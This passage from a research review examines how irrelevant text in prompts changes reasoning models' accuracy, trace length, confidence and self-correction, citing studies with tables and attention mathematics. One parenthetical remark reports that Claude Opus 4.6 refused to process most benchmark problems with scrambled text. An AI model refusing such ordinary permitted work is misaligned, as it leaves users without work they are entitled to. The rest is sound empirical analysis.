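Longer reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy when the distractors had nothing to do with calculation. Gema and colleagues replaced the probabilities with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the behaviour of language models. Accuracy stayed close to perfect at every reasoning length, dropping by at most about 2 percentage points. Some remarks were closer to misleading hints, such as a claim that 90% of models agree with a user who wants the total to be 4, but these also lowered accuracy very little.

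The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four collections of ordinary arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and GSM-IC. From GSM-IC they kept the distractors that should be hardest to ignore, those with a familiar character, a similar topic and a number in the range of the answer. None of the three models showed inverse scaling on any collection.

This is reassuring for school mathematics, but it isn't a test of very long reasoning, because the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems even when the prompt asked for more. The tasks also differ, since a GSM-IC problem gives the model a real calculation to do and an answer it can verify, while a model that has counted two games has only the distractors left to work on.

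Longer reasoning can also change which facts a model relies on when the prompt doesn't show which ones matter. In another task, models had to predict a student's grade out of 10 from data such as hours of study, sleep and exercise. Study time had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. For one student who studied 6.2 hours a day and whose real grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 after a short trace and 5 after a long one that focused on too much exercise and too little sleep. Including other students' records and grades in the prompt largely removed the effect for most models.

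### Noise from documents and conversations

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of distractors on seven reasoning models. It ran each of eleven existing tests, covering mathematics, science, questions about documents, software tool use and other skills, with and without added text. The added text was random documents, random conversations from a chatbot's logs, or text related to the question but useless for answering it. Most of these additions were longer than 12,000 tokens, which makes them bulk context, but those for the mathematics test were much shorter.

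Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the related text for the mathematics problems. Automated checks then looked for text that altered a question or gave away its answer, and removed only 2.7% of the examples across all the tests. These checks were much less strict than the one in Sturgeon's re-test of GSM-NoOp, where GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the clauses, so it may be possible to read some of the related text as relevant to the problems.

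The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from a model few people would call state of the art, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with related text. This average is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score, and the model's score on one of the tool tests fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, which is still large.

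The mathematics scores are more relevant here. They come from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random conversations | Related text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
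| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

Every model lost accuracy with every kind of added text. With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points, so the smallest differences mean little, but 21 losses out of 21 would be a remarkable coincidence. Related text did by far the most harm to DeepSeek-R1, while both Gemini models and gpt-oss-120b lost more to random documents. So text doesn't have to resemble the problem to cause errors when there is a lot of it. (One comparison looks suspicious. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat its 30-billion-parameter relative by 27 points on the unaltered problems, so the larger model may not have run properly.)

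Lee and colleagues also measured how similar each piece of added text was to its question, and found that greater similarity went with longer reasoning traces and lower accuracy. Longer added text went with slightly shorter outputs, if it had any relation to output length. They interpret this to mean that the model uses tokens on text that looks as though it might be useful. However, the similarity comparison mixes different questions and different kinds of text, and the most similar group presumably contains mostly the text that Gemini wrote to be confusing.

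They then repeated the ranking of five answers by length. Without added text, the longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others, so ranking by length doesn't automatically produce lower accuracy. With related text, the longer answers were less accurate on all four. These comparisons have the same weakness as the natural-length results for R1, because confusion can cause both the length and the error.

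### Rewarding the model for finding what matters

An outcome reward gives no credit for filtering out noise, so Lee and colleagues propose adding a second reward during training, the rationale-aware reward. While reasoning, the model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information between a pair of tags, and a separate model judges whether it picked the right material. The training questions come with various combinations of distractors and hints, so that there is something useful to find.

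They trained three models this way and compared them with models trained on the outcome reward alone. The average score was higher with the additional reward for all three models and all three kinds of noise. One of the gains they report, 55% over the untrained Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to result from an arithmetic error. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.7, not the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25%.

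The gains in mathematics are less consistent. On AIME, the models trained with the additional reward beat those trained with the outcome reward alone in six of the nine comparisons. Training the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with both rewards slightly lowered its accuracy with every kind of noise. The distilled Llama model gained the most, rising from 26.7% to 42.3% with related text added. But before training it scored only 41.0% without any added text, so some of that gain probably came from getting better at mathematics, not just at ignoring the added text.

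### Shakespeare before an olympiad problem

Rodionov and colleagues measured accuracy and the length of the reasoning trace on 400 olympiad-level problems, with and without 64,000 added tokens of Shakespeare, which no model should mistake for part of the problem.

| Model | Accuracy alone | With Shakespeare | Cost | Tokens alone | With Shakespeare | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 6.7 | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43% |
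| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 5.7 | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 9.8 | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 23,090 | 19,879 | 14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 4.0 | 29,615 | 23,380 | 21% |

All five models are newer than Claude Opus 4 and o3, but they don't include the largest commercial systems. Gemini's loss of 2.5 points (10 problems) could be chance if taken alone, but the loss for gpt-oss-120b is about three times its standard error. The researchers also ran 30 of the problems 50 times each with Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and most of the loss was on problems of medium or high difficulty.

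The paper's headline result, a 74% reduction in reasoning, came from a test in which the chat already contained an unrelated problem rather than Shakespeare. Gemini 3 Flash was answering graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Its reasoning traces shrank from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, while its accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.6% to 88.7%. The largest reduction with Shakespeare was on the same questions, where gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

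A model can therefore lose three quarters of its reasoning and score almost the same, or lose two thirds and score 21 points lower. One likely reason is that much of the lost reasoning was unnecessary. *Self-Verification Dilemma* reports that models often start checks that rarely change a result, and proposes discouraging a check when similar ones have almost never found an error. Skipping a check does no harm if the model has already answered correctly, but on a harder question that check might have caught an error.

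In another condition, Rodionov and colleagues put two problems in one prompt and asked for both answers. Accuracy fell by between 9.8 and 19.9 points, which was more than in the Shakespeare condition for four of the five models and the same for gpt-oss-120b. The model has to solve both problems, so neither is irrelevant and these losses are not due to distraction. The two conditions are easy to confuse because the paper cites falls of 9% to 15% when it discusses them together, although those figures match the two-problem scores.

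### Fewer checks on the same working

To find which part of the reasoning had become shorter, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in each trace, this time using 500 easier problems from MATH-500. Without Shakespeare, Qwen3-32B reached a first answer after 797 tokens on average and continued for another 2,624. With Shakespeare, it reached one after 698 tokens, 12% fewer, and continued for 1,677, 36% fewer. For Gemma 4, the reductions were 3% and 54%. Both models therefore reasoned for nearly as long before their first answer, but much less after it.

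This is the basis for the third explanation, that extra context reduces checking. But the extra text might instead have changed the working so that it needed less checking. To test this, the researchers took nearly finished traces that Qwen3-32B had written with extra text in the prompt, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones under different prompts. The working before the cut was identical each time, and only the text in front of it changed.

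With the problem alone in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. This rose to 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "but" fell from 46% to 20%. In one trace, the model had just confirmed by a second method that 196 has nine divisors. It then proposed another check when the prompt contained only the problem, but gave the answer when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

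This test gives stronger evidence than a comparison of complete traces, because the content of the working can't explain the difference. But the result doesn't hold equally for every model. Rodionov and colleagues describe their other results as the same trend, but for Gemma 4 the share of finished traces was practically the same with Shakespeare as without it, at 35.5% against 35.0% for one set of traces and 16.1% both times for another. An earlier exchange in the chat did have a large effect on Gemma, raising the shares to 56.8% and 32.9% respectively. Shakespeare must have shortened Gemma's traces in some way that this test doesn't capture.

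The models showed no sign of confusing the play with the problem. Qwen3-32B mentioned the play only briefly, if at all. Partway through one geometry problem, it wrote that the citizens drive Coriolanus into exile, added that this was irrelevant, and returned to the geometry. Text can evidently affect how much a model checks its work even when the model has identified the text as irrelevant.

The added text also made the model more confident. Rodionov and colleagues interrupted traces shortly before the end and had Qwen3-32B choose a phrase to rate how likely its answer was to be correct. For traces written without Shakespeare, it chose the highest rating 62.0% of the time when the problem stood alone and 90.4% of the time when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. A more confident model might well stop reasoning sooner. The effect was smaller when the model gave a number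 from 0 to 99 instead, with the share of top ratings rising only from 85.9% to 90.4%.

Reduced checking does not seem to be the whole cause of the lost accuracy, because a model can still lose accuracy when its traces stay about the same length. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3, a small open model, on reasoning examples, many of which had irrelevant text in front of them. Before the training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened its traces from 2,671 tokens to 1,908 and lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.1 points. After the training, the traces shortened only from 2,869 tokens to 2,806, but accuracy still fell by 2.3 points. With 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, accuracy fell by 5.4 points before the training and 6.3 after it.

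Either something other than reduced checking causes much of the loss, or the trained model had learned to write passages that look like checks but help little. Testing whether a forced check repairs an error requires intervening in the model's reasoning trace. A prompt that demanded the greatest possible thoroughness made gpt-oss-120b write somewhat more, but adding Shakespeare text still shortened its reasoning by 51%.

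### Why some text lengthens reasoning and other text shortens it

These experiments seem to contradict each other. Extra distractors made the Claude models reason for longer about two games, and related text was associated with longer traces in *Lost in the Noise*, but text from Shakespeare made traces shorter. The most likely explanation is that only some of the added text gives the model something to calculate. A probability or a limit of 38 games could be a clue, so a model can try one formula after another to fit it in, which it can't do with a speech from *Coriolanus*.

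Irrelevant text doesn't lengthen the reasoning just because it is about the same subject as the problem. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the traces of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B became slightly shorter still, and their accuracy hardly changed. The lemmas are mathematical but make no claim about the quantities in the problem, and their effect on checking was similar to that of the Shakespeare text.

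The length of the reasoning also depends on the amount of irrelevant text. For Qwen3.5-27B on MATH-500, a few hundred irrelevant tokens could shorten the reasoning by 18%, and much larger amounts shortened it by about half. The weak link between longer distractors and shorter outputs in *Lost in the Noise* fits this pattern. In a single prompt, a tempting number could lengthen the trace while the bulk of the text around it leads the model to skip some checks, so neither effect would be visible in the total length.

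The experiments also differ in other ways that could affect the results. The Shakespeare came before the problem and was labelled as old data, while the distractors in the counting questions were unlabelled and came between the two objects and the question. A direct test would give one model the same problem with a tempting number, a neutral passage, or both, at several lengths and with the same label or none. It would count the tokens before and after the first candidate answer separately.

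Reduced checking plausibly causes some errors with bulk context, where models stop soon after finding an answer. But it can't explain the answer of 26, because Claude Opus 4 had found the correct answer and kept reasoning.

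## Interventions that test whether models correct a bad step

When a model checks its own reasoning, it works from the same prompt as before, plus the wrong step it has already written. Whatever led it to use an irrelevant number may therefore lead it to accept that number again. In the pencil problem, a model that has subtracted the five short pencils can confirm that 48 − 9 = 39 and 39 − 5 = 34 and still miss the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

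### What a shared misreading would cost

Suppose that irrelevant text misleads a model on 100 of every 1,000 problems, and that the model's checks catch 80% of ordinary slips, such as a wrong multiplication. If these errors were like ordinary slips, the checks would repair 80 of them and leave 20, so 2% of all answers would be wrong. Now suppose that the check repeats the misreading in three quarters of the cases. Those 75 errors survive. The checks catch 20 of the other 25 and miss 5, so 80 answers stay wrong, or 8%. With $m$ for the share of problems where the text misleads the model, $s$ for the share of those where the check repeats the misreading, and $c$ for the share of ordinary slips that a check catches, the share still wrong is

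$$m\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-c)\,] = 0.10 \times (0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.20) = 0.08$$

In this invented example, 7.5% of the answers would still be wrong even if the checks caught every ordinary slip, which is why more careful checking might achieve so little.

However, 8% of the answers would also stay wrong if the check never repeated the misreading but caught only 20% of errors, whatever their cause. This would fit the fourth explanation, that revision mostly confirms the first answer. Final accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, so we need to know how well models correct errors unrelated to distraction.

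### How often a check changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of ordinary competition-style maths problems. Another model read each trace and marked every line that gave a possible final answer. People reviewed 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of them. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same trace.

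In over 90% of these comparisons, both answers were right or both were the same wrong answer. The share in which a wrong answer became right was mostly below 2%. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures understate how useful checking is, because most first answers were right and left nothing to correct. A model that confirms 39 four times adds four confirmations to the count, so the 90% partly reflects how often models recheck easy problems. Kang and colleagues found more rechecking on easy problems than on hard ones.

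A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later corrects. We can estimate this for Qwen3-8B because the researchers also ran it with a small detector that stopped the reasoning at the first answer. The last column below divides the accuracy gained by continuing by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a net figure, since continuing can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

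| Problem set | Correct when stopped at first answer | Correct after full trace | Wrong answers repaired (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

Continuing corrected about a fifth of the errors on average across the five sets, and about half on MATH-500, the easiest set. These estimates are probably a little high, because the detector must sometimes have mistaken an intermediate result for an answer and cut off a first attempt that was going well.

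The fourth explanation is partly right. Models correct some wrong answers, but on hard problems they leave most of them uncorrected. If a model is this poor at correcting ordinary errors, its failure to correct errors caused by distraction needs no separate explanation. But a model may fail to correct its answer to a hard olympiad problem because it can't solve the problem at all, which is hardly true of a school problem with one irrelevant number. The correction rate on easier problems, which is much higher, is therefore the better comparison.

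The method also leaves out any correction a model makes before it has an answer. A model that writes "the shorter pencils still count, so I'll ignore them" and then calculates 39 has dealt with the distractor, but Kang and colleagues would record only a correct first answer. People may also deal with distractors before they reach an answer, since most of those who solved Lawson and colleagues' chips problem said they had never added the other prices.

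Training seems to improve a model's first answer far more than its later checking. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while its later revisions contributed only 0.1 points more. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The researchers also trained two small models on sets of traces in which the share that corrected a wrong answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Regardless of that share, the chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

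*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) looks even earlier in the trace, comparing the answer a model gives from its first reasoning step alone with its answer at the end of the full trace. When the early answer was wrong, the final one was likely to be wrong too. The models also wrote about as much after a correct first step as after an incorrect one. The link between early and final errors might mean that early mistakes are hard to undo, but hard problems would also produce it by making both errors more likely. Separating these explanations requires inserting a mistake into a solution that is correct so far.

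### Planting an error in a good solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, did this with seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then changed something in the text, for example by moving a decimal point, replacing multiplication with division, or turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In another condition, all seven models continued the same altered openings, which a different model had written. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of them:

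| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | Own text altered | Foreign text altered | MATH-500, unaltered | Own text altered | Foreign text altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
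| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |

This is the best evidence that revision can work. An error in R1's own text lowered its score by 7.1 points on GSM8K and only 1.9 on MATH-500. The two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, did best with their own altered text, but the other three, which had no training in long reasoning, also sometimes recovered.

QwQ's score on GSM8K fell to 24.0% when it continued another model's text. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't begin its usual self-questioning after text in an unfamiliar style. QwQ recovered far more often from errors in its own text, so it was able to correct them, but whether it did depended on how the preceding text was written.

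In one printed example, Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered text used an overtime multiplier of 1.5, which would give her $475. Llama 3.3 70B's continuation cited the problem's multiplier of 1.2 and recalculated the overtime rate as $12 an hour, which would lead to the correct total of $460.

The model could correct this error because the altered text contradicted the prompt. Subtracting the short pencils doesn't contradict the prompt in this way, since the prompt does mention five of them, so checking the number against the prompt wouldn't reveal the mistake. Recovery from a changed number is therefore probably an upper limit on recovery from distraction, and R1's 89.3% doesn't show that it would reconsider a number that does appear in the problem.

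The planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. Another model wrote them even when the tested model had written the rest of the text, and a wrong decimal point is cruder than most of R1's natural mistakes. Silver and colleagues also ran most of the models through outside services and couldn't guarantee that every service continued the altered text as intended. If a service made R1 start the problem over instead, R1's score would partly measure new attempts rather than corrections.

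R1 recovered less often on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the original problems. When its own text was altered, it scored 80.0% on GSM-Symbolic and 90.0% on the matching originals. Some of the originals may have been in R1's training data, which would make an altered step easier to detect. But none of the other six models did noticeably worse on the new versions, and the samples were small.

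### Errors in the user's text and in the model's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same error either in outside text, such as the user's message, or in the model's own output. Models corrected many errors in outside text that they left uncorrected in their own output. This gap, called the "self-correction blind spot", averaged 64.5%. On school problems, errors in outside text prompted 179.5% more words such as "wait" than errors in the model's own output.

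*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarises the results for fourteen open models, reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. So these models could often find the error but didn't check for it without the added word. This failure differs from a shared misreading, because a model that had misread the problem would still misread it after "Wait" was added.

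This may be compatible with QwQ's better recovery from its own text, because the two studies make different comparisons. Silver and colleagues put the foreign text inside the model's own solution, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* compares the model's solution with the user's message. Models may be more critical of text in a user's message, wherever it came from, and may also be more likely to check for errors after text in their own style.

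### Planting the wrong problem

The errors so far all occurred in attempts at the right problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, also planted reasoning about other problems. They tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and programming. At the start of the trace they inserted one of four kinds of text:

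- vague remarks with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step"
- reasoning about an unrelated question, for example one on photosynthesis in place of a problem about polynomials
- reasoning about a slightly changed version of the question
- an incorrect solution to the actual question

The researchers left the reasoning trace unfinished so that the model could still identify and correct the problem. Accuracy fell with all four kinds of text, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

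In a separate test, the researchers showed the models a question and a piece of reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning solved that question or a different one. The larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost every time, yet they often continued it when it appeared in their own trace. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the test question specifies exactly what to look for.

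Yang and colleagues then read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after it had received the first tenth of an unrelated piece of reasoning. In 28, the model continued the unrelated reasoning. In 29 of the 30, it rechecked its work at least once, but only by checking a step within the line of reasoning it was already following. In 16 of 30 successful cases, the model identified that it was working on the wrong question, and in another 9 it returned to the right one when it wrote its final response. The other 5 were lucky guesses.

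Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was an incorrect solution or a complete solution to the changed question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. For the other kinds of text, including unrelated reasoning, the gain was 2 to 13 points. A prompt to think again seems to help most when the model is already working on the right problem or a similar one.

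Larger models also recovered less often from short pieces of unrelated reasoning. The smallest distilled model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other families of models showed a similar pattern. Better general ability evidently doesn't guarantee better recovery. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, and they don't include DeepSeek-R1 itself, which recovered well from altered numbers.

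This experiment is also more extreme than adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. A model that reads a cat fact doesn't usually start solving a problem about cats, and Qwen3-32B kept working on its geometry problem with *Coriolanus* in the prompt. The planted text may do more harm because it appears where the model's own reasoning would be.

### A model's earlier solutions as irrelevant text

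A model's own correct working can also be irrelevant to its next task. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. By the time a model reached the last one, its context contained its full working on the others.

Accuracy on the last problem fell for all five open-weights models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to attention that stays on the earlier working. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only with a single problem and with four in sequence, because longer tests cost too much. The revised paper describes these three as more resilient and reports the decline only for the open-weights models, so it is not good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 suffers from the effect. (Claude's average drop of 52% elsewhere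 in the paper comes from problems with scrambled text, most of which it refused to process.)

The decline has other possible causes. Golikov and colleagues limited the whole sequence to 128,000 tokens and counted a response that reached the limit as a failure. A model that uses 30,000 tokens on each of three earlier problems has only 38,000 left for the last. They report how often responses reached the limit, which shows where this is a concern. The models may also have checked their work on the last problem less, as Qwen3-32B did when Rodionov and colleagues put more text before identical working.

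### An old conclusion against new evidence

If a wrong step in the context makes an error hard to correct, starting again should work better than checking. Li, Shi and Li (2026) compared the two in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using factual questions instead of maths. In one example, they changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace throughout a set of passages, and the model wrote a trace that reached the changed answer. They then restored the original passages and asked for the answer again. They also ran the test in reverse, from the original passages to the changed ones.

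For Qwen3-14B, on 638 pairs of passages, the answers were as follows:

| Method | Followed the old trace | Followed the current passages | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish from the old trace | 72.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to verify | 73.6% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Reason afresh, with the old trace as notes | 4.4% | 86.6% | 9.0% |

The instruction was to check the trace against the passages and follow the passages if the two conflicted. It made almost no difference, while fresh reasoning almost eliminated the old answer. The 86.6% is close to the 90.2% the model achieved when it first reasoned from the same passages.

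This experiment shows that telling a model to check an old trace is no substitute for having it reason again. It doesn't show that verification fails, because the model had little chance to verify anything. The researchers inserted the old trace, closed the reasoning section and let the model write a short answer. When told to check the trace, the model wrote only about 9 new tokens on average, too few to compare the trace with several passages. When it reasoned afresh, it wrote about 77.

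When the model reasoned afresh, it could still see the old trace, which the prompt described as notes that might be outdated or wrong. A wrong conclusion can therefore stay in the context without doing much harm, as long as the model has a reason to doubt it and room to work out another answer.

The order of the text matters too. In another condition, Qwen3-14B received the old trace in the user's message, followed by the current passages, and answered without further reasoning. It followed the passages in 60.1% of cases, but this fell by 31.3 points when the trace came after the passages. The fall was similar for Gemma 4 E4B but only 7.2 points for gpt-oss-20b on these questions. Telling the model that it had written the trace didn't make it rely on the trace more. In ordinary reasoning, the model's working always comes after the problem, which is the order in which two of these three models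 followed the passages much less often.

Applying this experiment's results to irrelevant text is an inference. An outdated trace was right when the model wrote it, and the current passages openly contradict it. Someone who mistakenly subtracts the short pencils would find no such contradiction in the problem.

### Removing the irrelevant text before and after the reasoning

Li and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring distraction. Each question comes with a few passages that contain the answer and many that don't. In MuSiQue, one of their two collections, two to four of the twenty passages are needed to answer the question. They removed the unneeded passages either before the model reasoned or only afterwards, when it gave its answer.

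Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when every passage stayed in the prompt throughout. Removing the irrelevant passages after the model had written its trace raised this to 39.5%, and removing them before it wrote the trace raised it to 47.0%. The later removal therefore recovered little more than a third of the lost accuracy, so most of the harm had already passed into the trace. All six models in this comparison gained more from the earlier removal.

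This is close to a test of the first explanation. If revision failed only because the irrelevant text was still in the prompt, deleting that text should have recovered most of the loss. But the models again gave a short answer without further reasoning, so the result shows how much a finished trace determines the answer. A model that kept reasoning at length might recover more.

Irrelevant passages also made it harder for some models to drop an old conclusion. When the researchers added them to the conflict test that put the trace in the user's message, the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that followed the current passages fell from 60.1% to 45.5%. On MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b's share fell from 62.1% to 41.3%. Gemma 4 E4B's share hardly changed on the first collection, falling from 74.2% to 73.9%.

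The most difficult case was a trace written from irrelevant passages alone. Li and colleagues took questions that gpt-oss-20b had got wrong after writing such a trace and replaced the irrelevant passages with the ones it needed. The model corrected 4.1% of the answers when it finished from its old trace, 32.4% when it received that trace in a new message, and about 50% when it wrote a new trace from the right passages.

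A fresh start helped in these tests partly because the model had better evidence the second time. If a model restarts a maths problem with the irrelevant sentence still in the prompt, its wrong working is gone but the distraction remains, so there is no reason to expect the second attempt to be more accurate on average than the first. The majority vote helped Codex on Shi and colleagues' problems only because it compared many attempts, and the wrong answers varied more than the right ones.

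## Measurements inside the model

Attention can let an irrelevant sentence in the prompt influence every new token, but final answers show only the end result. With open-weights models, researchers can also examine the calculation itself. They can hide tokens, block particular connections, or delete single words, and record how the next prediction changes.

### Why every token gets some weight

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. When the model computes the next token, each head gives every earlier token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

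$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each token also has a value, $v_i$, which is a list of numbers. The head's output is the weighted sum of these values, $\sum_i w_i v_i$. Since $e^{s_i}$ is positive for any finite score, every token gets a weight above zero unless the software masks it.

Suppose that a problem has 40 relevant tokens with a score of 4, and that the prompt also contains an off-topic sentence of 12 tokens with a score of 0. As $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the irrelevant tokens receive

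$$\frac{12}{40 \times 54.6 + 12} \approx 0.5\%$$

of the weight. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens instead of 12, their share is 16,000 / 18,184, or about 88%. Each irrelevant token still has a tiny weight, but together they have reduced the share of the relevant tokens from 99.5% to 12%.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this spreading is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits while the number of tokens grows. But the scores don't have to grow much to prevent it. To keep a share $c$ of the weight on $k$ relevant tokens among $m$ irrelevant ones, the gap between their scores has to be at least

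$$\Delta = \ln\left(\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

For the 40 relevant tokens to keep 90% of the attention weight, their scores must exceed those of the irrelevant tokens by 1.0 when there are 12 irrelevant tokens, by 8.2 when there are 16,000, and by 10.5 when there are 160,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) points out that the required gap grows logarithmically, and studies an alternative formula that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

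The worked example proves little about real models. Training can produce scores further apart than 4 and 0. A model also has many heads, so one can spread its weight over the Shakespeare text while another concentrates on the numbers in the problem. And a token with a large weight adds almost nothing to the output if its value is close to zero.

Attention weights are also a poor guide to which words do harm. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) cancelled the contribution of the 5% of prompt tokens that received the most attention. Gemma 3 27B's score on GSM8K fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, presumably because many of those tokens were needed. The same treatment hardly changed the score of the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B.

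### Hiding the filler from the model

If long prompts cause errors by diluting attention, hiding the irrelevant tokens should prevent those errors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took existing problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information needed and the question. The filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham in one version and blank spaces in another. In a third version, they masked the filler, which forced its attention weight to zero. The model could then attend only to the tokens of the original short prompt, although these were now further apart.

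Accuracy still fell. The table gives the percentage score without filler and the change in percentage points for each amount of masked filler. In the adding task, the model gets the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them.

| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
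| Llama 3.1 8B, adding | 97.0 | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, adding | 66.0 | −5.0 | −11.0 | −19.0 | −34.0 |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because the masked tokens had no weight. The models could also still retrieve the problem. In a separate test with 30,000 tokens, Llama copied out 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without a mistake, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Du and colleagues connect the losses to training, which biases models towards the positions that occur most often in the training data.

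However, the masked test may exaggerate the effect of distance. Ordinary text doesn't contain empty gaps of 30,000 positions. On a coding test, Llama lost 50.0 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces. Filler that the model can't attend to should hardly do more harm than filler it can, so the empty gap itself may lower scores. Mistral's longest prompts were also close to its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

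The position of the filler also matters. Rodionov and colleagues put Shakespeare before the whole problem, where it doesn't separate the parts of the problem from each other or from the working. Llama and Mistral represent position through the distance between tokens, so masked filler there should change almost nothing. When Du and colleagues instead put spaces there that the models could attend to, scores fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. With this layout, the harm probably comes through attention to the filler, even though blank spaces have no distracting content.

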